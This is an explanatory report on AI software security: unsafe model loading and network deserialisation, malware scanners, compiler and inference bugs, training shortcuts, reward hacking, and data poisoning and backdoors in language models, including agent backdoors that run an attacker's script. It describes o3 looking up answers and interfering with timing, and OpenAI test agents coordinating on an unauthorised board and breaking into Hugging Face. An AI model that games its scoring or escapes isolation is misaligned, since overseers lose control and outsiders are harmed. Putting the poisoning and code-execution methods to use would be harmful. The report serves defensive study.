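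It is hard to tell how many computers were exposed. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package, which the attack requires. Both figures include repeated downloads by automated systems. Pluto argues that computers with kernels installed are the most valuable targets, since they tend to be GPU servers with access to cloud accounts and training data. That is plausible, but the kernels figure is still the better guide to how many installations were at risk. Pluto reports no attack that used the flaw.

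PyTorch had a comparable problem a year earlier. Its weights_only option was supposed to make loading safe, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious model file bypass it. Pluto Security says the attacker's code runs while PyTorch deserialises the file. Digregorio and colleagues, who reproduced the flaw, found that the attack took effect only when the model processed an input, and they could use it to carry out only part of one of their four attack scenarios. If they are right, a check that monitors only model loading would miss this attack.

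### Settings that name a function

Unit 42 found a more direct route from settings to code in three research libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, for building AI models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. All three passed settings to Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that takes a name and arguments and builds the corresponding object. The three libraries used it only to build objects from their own classes, and their developers appear to have overlooked that it can call any function Python can find. One of Python's built-in functions runs text as a program, so an attacker could name this function in the settings and supply the program as its argument.

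Uni2TS and FlexTok accept only safetensors weights. In Uni2TS, the attack went into config.json. FlexTok could also read settings from the safetensors file's metadata block, so a valid safetensors file could still deliver code. The format protects the loading of weights but does not control how a library later uses the metadata.

The repairs also differ in quality. Hydra's maintainers added a warning to the documentation and wrote a list of forbidden function names. Unit 42 easily bypassed the list, because Python modules import one another, so the same function is available under many names. NeMo's developers instead check the object that a name refers to. If a name begins like part of NeMo but refers to an operating system function, NeMo rejects it.

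Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws by December 2025, although the NeMo flaw had probably existed since at least 2020. Unit 42 also identified more than a hundred Python libraries that models on the Hub use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. A library can use Hydra safely, so these libraries are worth checking but are not known to be vulnerable.

### The same mistake over a network

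LMCache stores intermediate results from language models so that a server does not have to compute them again. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that its multiprocess mode deserialises messages unsafely, so anyone who can send it a message can run code without logging in. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), an attacker can exploit the flaw when the server listens on an address that other computers can reach. The Hacker News reported that no fix existed, but OffSeq's entry of 16 October excludes version 0.5.6 from the affected range, which suggests that this version fixes the flaw.

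This attack needs only a network connection, so closing the port to strangers blocks it. Scanning model files would not help, because the attack involves no model file. Closing the port would not protect users of Transformers or NeMo, because in those cases the developer fetches the malicious file.

| Software | What carries the attack | What runs the attacker's code | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) | config.json | The kernel loader imports a package from the Hub | Version 5.3.0, March 2026 |
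| NeMo (CVE-2025-23304) | A settings file inside the model archive | Hydra calls the function that the settings name | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS (CVE-2026-22584) | config.json | Hydra calls the function that the settings name | July 2025 |
| FlexTok | config.json or safetensors metadata | Hydra calls the function that the settings name | June 2025 |
| LMCache (CVE-2026-105192) | A network message | LMCache deserialises the message | Apparently version 0.5.6 |

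According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, LMDeploy, a program for serving language models, unpickles messages from other servers before checking that they are of the expected type, so any code in a message runs before the check.

Developers have also spread this mistake by reusing each other's code. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports that the security firm Oligo found the same unsafe unpickling of network messages in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang.

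### How well scanners catch malicious models

The Hub runs several scanners on uploaded files. Most are *static*, meaning they check a file for known signs of an attack without running it. Digregorio and colleagues describe how static scanning failed for CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that let a model in Keras's supposedly safe format run code even in the framework's safe mode. After the disclosure, Hugging Face added detection rules for the flaw from the security company Protect AI, but other scanners on the Hub still missed files that exploited it weeks later.

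Their own tool, RE-MOAT, is *dynamic*, meaning it runs the model and monitors the framework's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, start a program or connect to another computer. One PyTorch model makes much the same requests as another, unlike text editors, which may differ widely. The researchers recorded the requests of 600 harmless models that they generated and about 1,000 from the Hub, checked them by hand, and drew up a short list of permitted actions for each framework and phase (loading or inference). RE-MOAT reports any action outside the list.

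In their threat model, the attacker publishes a malicious model or sends it to the victim, has no other access to the victim's computer, and wants to take control of it. They assume the framework is not malicious but may have flaws. Attacks on the model's predictions, such as making a model deliberately overlook tumours, are out of scope.

The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 31 attacks, and it detected all of them. They built 23 from eight CVEs (seven in Keras and one in PyTorch) and four from a Keras weakness that was not yet public. The other four came from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who misused legitimate TensorFlow functions during inference. The researchers set the lists of permitted actions before they ran any attack, which makes the result more credible. However, the attacks had conspicuous aims, such as sending a private key to a remote server, and none tried to evade RE-MOAT.

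The researchers then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras model files from the Hub. RE-MOAT flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. That count is a minimum, since they didn't inspect the files that raised no alarm, left out another 10,815 because of missing libraries, and tested only loading, which would miss an attack that starts during inference. The sample also doesn't show what share of public models use unsafe formats, because the researchers selected files by format.

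Finally, they compared RE-MOAT with five other defences on 334 pickle-based models from an earlier study. They relabelled 21 of the malicious models as harmless because these did no damage to the computer, and 18 of the 21 only printed a message or did something similar. The table gives the results with both sets of labels.

| Defence | False alarms, new labels | Missed attacks, new labels | False alarms, earlier labels | Missed attacks, earlier labels |
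|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels, which are reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether a model will harm her computer. The operator of a model hub might prefer the earlier labels, because if a model prints a message on loading, its publisher can run code on other people's machines. PyTorch's weights_only option stopped every attack under either set of labels, but it also blocked about four in ten harmless models, which gives developers a reason to switch it off.

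A malicious model could also check whether someone is monitoring it and do nothing until it runs on a victim's computer, as ordinary malware often does. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model on the Hub that did this, and RE-MOAT has no defence against it.

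## Unexpected behaviour on ordinary inputs

A radiologist sends an ordinary chest scan to the hospital's AI service, which reports a pneumonia that isn't there. This is unexpected behaviour rather than a corner case, because the scan resembles thousands that the vendor used for training and testing. It also isn't a software vulnerability in the sense used so far, because nobody has broken a security rule. The cause may still be a bug in the code, but the bug counts as a vulnerability only if someone can use it to get past a security rule.

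### Judging an answer without a specification

If a program is supposed to sort a list of names, anyone can check its output. The names must be in alphabetical order, and none may be missing or added. This rule is a complete specification, because it determines whether any given output is right.

The scan reader has no such rule. The vendor has only labelled scans, and each label gives the right answer for that scan alone. If the model is right on 95% of the scans held back for testing, the vendor knows roughly how often to expect a mistake, but not which new scans the model will get wrong. The vendor finds out about a mistake when a radiologist disagrees with the model or the patient's illness takes a different course from the one the model's answer suggested.

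Designers sometimes learn only after a release that the behaviour they intended was the wrong choice. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool Claude Code because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff. The code had worked as intended throughout, but the tests could measure only the loss in quality, not whether users would accept it.

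Comparing two programs can partly substitute for a specification. If both are supposed to do the same calculation, a tester can run them and look for differences, even if she doesn't know the right answer.

### Wrong numbers without a crash

Frameworks such as PyTorch can run a model in two ways. In eager mode, the framework carries out each operation as it comes. It can also compile the model first, rewriting the calculation as faster code, often by merging several operations into one. Compiling should not change the model's answers, apart from tiny rounding differences.

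Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, used this to build a fuzzer called FUEL. One language model writes small test models. A second reads what happened in the last test, such as an error message or a list of the framework code it reached, and advises the first on what to try next. FUEL runs every test model in both modes. If both crash, the test was invalid. If only one crashes, or if the outputs differ too much, FUEL has found a possible bug. Two numbers a (eager) and b (compiled) count as equal if

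|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 · |b|

FUEL found 104 previously unknown bugs, 98 in PyTorch and six in TensorFlow. The developers confirmed 93, fixed 53 and rejected five, and 14 received CVE numbers. These totals include crashes as well as wrong results. In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, FUEL found eight bugs with 3,587 tests, while an older fuzzer, NeuRI, found two with 632,310. The counts are small, but they suggest that unusual combinations of operations matter more than the number of tests.

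One of the PyTorch bugs became CVE-2025-46148. The test model takes a block of random numbers and adds a border that mirrors the numbers near the edge. It then flattens the result into one row, cuts the row in half and calculates the distance between the halves. The April 2025 bug report, which has a copy on Hugging Face, gives the results for two blocks, including a run in eager mode with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 32-bit ones.

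| Calculation | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Eager, 32-bit | 22.9208 | 22.6405 |
| Compiled, 32-bit | 23.1078 | 21.4387 |
| Eager, 64-bit | 22.9208 | 22.6405 |

For the second block, the two 32-bit results differ by 1.2018, more than fifty times what FUEL's rule allows. The 64-bit run agrees with the eager result, so the compiled result is wrong. PyTorch gave no error message.

Yang and colleagues traced the error to Inductor, PyTorch's compiler, which tried to merge the padding, flattening and cutting into a single step. Inductor treated the remainder of a division as always positive, although it could be zero.

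Such an assumption could do damage when a program adds a mirrored border to a row of numbers. If the row has four numbers, at positions 0 to 3, and the border adds one place at each end, the number for place i in the longer row comes from position 3 − |3 − |i − 1|| in the original. For i = 0, this correctly gives position 1. But a compiler that assumes i is at least 1 may shorten |i − 1| to i − 1. For i = 0, the formula then gives position −1, which is outside the row, so the program reads a number from the wrong place and keeps running.

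If the hospital's vendor tests its model in eager mode and compiles it only for the finished service, the tests will not reveal a fault like this. Testing the compiled version would help if the errors were large enough to change some of the findings.

Comparing the two modes also misses any error that occurs in both. Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements*, ran the same test models on three frameworks, TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore. They report 19 new crashes, of which developers confirmed 16, and 175 bugs in which a framework returned NaN (not a number) or the frameworks disagreed. A disagreement shows that at least one result is wrong, but not which one. The figures suggest that testing only for crashes would miss most of the faults.

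### A CVE without an attack

CVE numbers are meant for vulnerabilities, but nobody had attacked anything through the Inductor bug. In *CVE-2025-46148*, shaoyuyoung, who found the bug, proposes an attacker who asks for the model to be compiled and gets incorrect results, which could lead to dangerous decisions. This threat model is weak because someone who can decide how the hospital's service compiles its model already has considerable control over it, and couldn't choose which answers come out wrong.

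A stronger case would be an attacker who publishes a model built to behave well in eager mode and badly once compiled, hoping that users test it one way and run it the other. But the attacker would have to plant this behaviour deliberately, by designing the model around the bug. FUEL also found CVE-2025-55559 in TensorFlow, which fits the definition of a vulnerability more easily. A certain setting makes the compiled model fail with an error while the eager one runs. A customer who is allowed to submit models to a shared service could perhaps use this bug to disrupt the service for others.

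MITRE's entry for the Inductor bug, *CVE-2025-46148* (2025), also describes the bug incorrectly. It states that PyTorch's distance function gives incorrect results "when eager is used", but the bug report shows that eager mode gives the correct ones. The mistake probably comes from the report's title, which says that the function "outputs incorrect results with eager", apparently meaning compared with eager mode. The fault is probably not in the distance function either. Yang and colleagues show a version of the test model that subtracts one half of the data from the other instead of calling that function, and the compiled result is still wrong.

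Other catalogues have copied the error. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46148* repeats the sentence about eager mode and offers no mitigation, although running the model without compiling it would avoid the fault. A user who believed the entry might switch from eager mode to the faulty compiler. Debian's *CVE-2025-46148* lists PyTorch 1.7.1 and 1.13.1 as vulnerable, but PyTorch has included the compiler only since the 2.x versions, so these packages are probably unaffected.

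The severity score is also odd. The US agency CISA, whose assessment is part of MITRE's record, gave the bug 5.3 out of 10. It listed a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, even though the bug changes results and exposes no data. CISA recorded no known exploitation. OSV's *CVE-2025-46150* (2025), about a different PyTorch function that gives inconsistent results when compiled, has the same score and stated impacts.

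The Inductor bug is, by the definition used here, unexpected behaviour that arises in the software stack. Engineers who run PyTorch need to know about it whatever its category, and a CVE entry is one way to tell them. But the entry may lead them to look for an intruder when they should be checking their models' old results.

### How Claude's answers got worse in August 2025

Wrong numbers are even harder to notice in a language model, because the model may give different answers to the same question even when nothing is wrong. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

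The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests over its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

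The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third involved a compiler again. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then the server discards the unlikely ones and picks one of the rest at random. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token, and had added a workaround.

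The error occurred because different parts of the program used numbers of different precision. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4010. In the 16-bit format that Claude's models use for these probabilities, both round to about 0.4004, so the tokens tie. In 32 bits, the second has the higher probability. The compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so two parts of the program could get different results for which token was most probable, and the program could drop that token altogether.

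In late August 2025, engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had masked another bug, in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most likely tokens. This operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration, how many requests the server processed together, and even whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected one model, Haiku 3.5, and replaced the approximate operation with an exact one.

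Losing the most probable token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a model that drafts radiology reports gives "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 6%. If the server loses "left", it will output "right" about 60% of the time.

The company's tests missed the three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Someone outside the company would have found it hard to tell these bugs from a deliberate change to the model. Retraining the model would not have fixed them, because all three were in the software stack.

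The complaints of spring 2026 had other causes. Anthropic found nothing wrong with the systems that run the models, but it found two mistakes, besides the new default, in how Claude Code used the models. In one, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests.

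The other mistake was an instruction to keep answers short, which the company added to the text given to Claude before each session. Weeks of testing showed no harm. After users complained, broader testing found that the instruction lowered results on one test by 3%. This fault was in the data layer because the instruction was part of the model's input.

### Misleading correlations in training data

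Training lowers a model's average error using any pattern in the data that helps, so the hospital's model could learn to treat the marking on a portable X-ray machine's images as a sign of pneumonia.

A model can score well with this shortcut. Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor has 10,000 training scans, and 1,000 of them come from the portable machine in intensive care. Of these, 800 show pneumonia, against 450 of the other 9,000. A model that relied only on the machine's marking would make 200 false alarms and miss 450 cases, so it would be right on 93.5% of the scans without using any information about the lungs. It would do about as well on the test scans held back from training, because they come from the same hospital.

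Now another hospital buys the service and uses its portable machine for everyone who has trouble standing. If 100 of its 1,000 portable scans show pneumonia, the same shortcut produces 900 false alarms. A real model would combine the marking with signs in the lungs, so the damage would be smaller but harder to recognise.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a real case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained models on scans from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so recognising where a scan came from was enough to help a model greatly in guessing the diagnosis. A model could identify the hospital system with more than 99.9% accuracy. The researchers measured how well a pneumonia model ranked sick patients above healthy ones,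 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new scans from those systems, but 0.815 on scans from a third. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as differences in patients or labelling.

To remove a correlation of this kind, the vendor has to retrain the model, either after collecting scans in which the marking and the disease don't go together or after hiding the marking. But the vendor has to suspect the marking first, and it has no reason to if the model does well in tests.

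### Rewards that miss the goal

Developers often train language models further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward stands in for what the developers want. For a programming task, it might be the share of automatic tests that the model's program passes. But a model can pass the tests by changing them, or by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

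In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in the way its tasks were scored. One task was to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer for comparison. o3's code looked up this answer instead of calculating it, and also interfered with the timing.

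METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its runs on HCAST, a larger and more varied set. One likely reason for the gap is that the model could see how the scoring worked in RE-Bench. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often o3 would cheat an ordinary user, who has no scoring program to show it. Everyday programming is closer to RE-Bench, because developers let models read and run automated tests.

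Reward hacking, like the pneumonia shortcut, arises because training favours whatever raises the measured result. But here the model can also take actions, such as searching for a weak point in the scoring and changing files to exploit it. Repairing the scoring program stops that particular trick. If training has already rewarded such tricks, though, the tendency remains in the weights, and the model may look for another.

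### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them. It published its account in August, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

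METR examined the agents' behaviour separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents took part in the test, supposedly in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

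This looks like reward hacking on a larger scale, since the agents focused on the scoring rather than the task. METR inferred their motive from what they wrote and did, which does not establish that past rewards caused the behaviour. The case is also a less clear-cut example of unexpected behaviour than a misread scan, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack computers and only their choice of target was unexpected.

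The reason for the intrusion made little difference to Hugging Face, which had an intruder in its systems just as it would have with a human attacker. The usual threat model covers outsiders getting in, but OpenAI needed one that covered its own agent getting out. An agent that can run programs and reach a network can also act on other people's systems without an outsider tricking it into doing so. Its operator therefore has to treat it as a possible attacker and limit which computers it can reach and which passwords it can use. Those limits also have to hold when the agent looks for a way around them, and the supposed isolation failed to do so in July.

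## Poisoned training data

The hospital's model could learn by accident to treat one machine's markings as a sign of pneumonia. Someone who controls part of the training data can plant such a link on purpose, which is called data poisoning. The code still works as written, but some of the training data are false.

The crudest kind of poisoning lowers a model's general accuracy. A labelling contractor with a grudge could swap the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" on thousands of scans, a method that *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* calls label flipping. The vendor would probably notice, because the model would do badly on correctly labelled test scans. The contractor would also need many false labels, since large neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their training data.

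Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong on inputs that the attacker has chosen, such as the scans of one patient. Average accuracy over thousands of test scans won't reveal this. A backdoor also leaves ordinary answers intact, but it makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a certain trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the inputs in advance.

### A backdoor in the scan reader

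Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor by its target answer, its trigger and the function that adds the trigger to an input. Suppose the contractor wants the answer "healthy" and uses a small bright square in the corner of the scan as the trigger. Write T(x) for scan x with the square added. If the training set has n untouched scans and m altered ones, training minimises

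(1/(n + m)) · [Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(T(xⱼ); w), "healthy")]

Suppose the vendor has 10,000 scans. The contractor picks 50 that show tumours, adds the square and labels them healthy, so m = 50 and n = 9,950. Because the lungs in these 50 scans contradict their labels, the model can make the second sum small only by memorising each scan or by learning that the square means "healthy". The square is easier to learn, and because it appears in no other scan, learning it does not raise the first sum. Whether 50 scans are enough depends on the model and the mark.

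The vendor's usual test would not reveal the poisoning. If the vendor holds back 1,000 of the 10,000 scans at random for the test, about five of them will have the square. These scans also have false labels, so the test counts the model's wrong answers on them as correct.

A contractor who can change labels but not images could still plant a backdoor by choosing something already visible in a few scans, such as a certain necklace clasp, and labelling all of those scans healthy. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites research by Jha and colleagues, who inserted a trigger using only false labels. It also shows an early example by Gu and colleagues, whose model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

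### How poison gets into a training set

Labelled data are expensive, so developers buy them or use public collections, and anyone who handles the data before they reach the developer can alter them. Users can also poison the data if developers keep training a model on data from its daily operation, as Kiribuchi and colleagues assume they do. For example, if the hospital's vendor retrains on radiologists' corrections, anyone with access to the correction tool can add false labels.

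Far more people can tamper with training data taken from public web pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten collections of images. To avoid storage costs and legal trouble, the maintainers published lists of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each user downloaded the images separately. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M.

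The researchers tested on their own computers what such an attacker could achieve. They replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, without changing any captions, and trained an image model on the result. The poisoning was targeted and used no trigger. In 60% of their attempts, the model put a chosen image in the wrong category they had picked for it.

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on fixed dates. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page, usually to within half an hour. An edit made just before then remains in the copy even if a volunteer undoes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious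 edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles, although Wikipedia would probably have blocked anyone who tried this at that scale.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the image collections through expired domains and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six collections added a *hash* for each image, a short code calculated from the file's bytes that changes if the file does. They also added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download tool. But three collections released after the warning had no hashes. The problem remains for ordinary web text. Graf and colleagues (2026), cited in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that poisoned text can get through a realistic process for collecting web pages.

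### Does a larger model need more poison?

Language models first learn from a huge body of text (*pretraining*). Developers then train them on smaller, selected sets of examples (*fine-tuning*) to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text in pretraining as a share of the total. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the text, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes too much for an attacker to supply.

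Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half that amount and on double. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

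The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the models' output with and without the trigger using *perplexity*, which is higher the less predictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

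The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The extra clean text did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

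Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed the pretraining of an existing model to plant a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The finding extends to one harmful behaviour, but only when the poison is in the fine-tuning data. In pretraining, the researchers tested whether poison could make a model output gibberish or German, behaviours that are easy to learn and measure. They did not test whether a few hundred web documents could make a model write insecure code or misuse a computer. Their largest model was also small compared with commercial systems.

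They did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training either, but they tried a simplified version in which they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost removed it from the other model, Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well.

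### Tests of more harmful backdoors in 2026

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a command that downloads a script from an attacker's website and executes it. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, including examples of safe behaviour, and used reinforcement learning to improve their performance on command-line tasks.

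Some poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command after seeing the trigger. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated the rule as fact. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

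After all the clean training, with the file-path trigger, the largest model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The average success rate for a single attempt must be lower, but at least about 8%. With the rare characters, the model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of the prompts. These results are for the documents that stated the rule as a fact. The sample conversations planted a much weaker backdoor, with rates of 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare characters. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never gave the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

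Larger models were again more susceptible. The file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so this comparison does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the amount of training text grows.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the largest model and the rare characters. The attack worked on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), but on only 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger result with a tenth as many documents. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the behaviour was harder to learn and the model went through more clean training afterwards, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The low figures are also uncertain because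 they come from a single run, in which a dose larger than 2,500 documents worked on only 0.8% of prompts.

Other research concerns fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to plant a backdoor in one 4-billion-parameter model, to make an agent secretly use one of its tools. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, so there was no suspicious phrase to find. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger one needed fewer poisoned examples, though the larger model had at most three runs for each number of examples tested.

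| Experiment | Stage of training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | A chosen response to inputs of a certain length | 90 gave 91% success on average |
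| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Secret use of a tool | Fewer than 750 failed, about 1,000 often worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean training | Running the attacker's script | 2,500 gave 1.4% success in 32 attempts |

The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one simple behaviour. The evidence better supports the broader claim that adding clean data gives little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but none of these experiments tested that claim in pretraining with a behaviour as harmful as the one Hu and colleagues planted.

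### Images that change when a program shrinks them

Checking training images by eye can fail because the model may not receive the picture that the person sees. Most image models accept only one size of input, so preprocessing code shrinks each image first. In an *image-scaling attack*, the attacker prepares a file that looks like one picture at full size and another after shrinking.

Suppose the scanner produces images of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and the hospital's model takes 200 by 200. The simplest way to shrink an image keeps one pixel from each block of 10 by 10, so only 40,000 of the 4 million pixels reach the model. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can make them form a scan with a tumour, while the rest still show healthy lungs. At full size, the changed pixels are scattered specks that are easy to overlook.

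A reviewer sees healthy lungs labelled "healthy" and approves the scan, but once the scan is shrunk for training, the model learns from an image of a tumour with that label. The attacker could hide a backdoor's trigger in the same way. The differences between file parsers that Xiao and colleagues noticed could also deceive a reviewer, but in this attack the shrinking code works as documented.

The vendor can prevent this by averaging all the pixels in each block, which forces an attacker to change much of the visible picture. Some other methods, such as bilinear interpolation, may still use only a few pixels per block when they shrink an image this much. The vendor could also show reviewers the shrunken version. Neither change repairs a model already trained on the poisoned images.

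### How well the defences work

A provenance record lists where each item came from and can include its hash. Checking hashes prevents the attack through expired domains if the maintainer calculated them before the attacker took over. But websites often resize and recompress images for harmless reasons, which changes their hashes. Carlini and colleagues tried the check on a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded about 60% of the available images. Hash checks also can't detect poison that was in the file from the start, such as the contractor's altered scans.

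For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying the release of each copy by a day and applying corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that volunteers undo 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay would cut the malicious edits in the copy to a fifth, but it would not stop an edit that looks correct to readers.

Developers can try to filter out poisoned items before training. In the experiment with gibberish, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 60% of the poison would have been enough to stop the 250-document attack. If the attacker had published 2,500 documents, the filter would have had to catch 96% to leave only 100. An attacker can easily publish more documents, while a stricter filter also removes more harmless text. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*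 (2026) points out that even harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety training, which makes them hard for a filter to recognise by their content.

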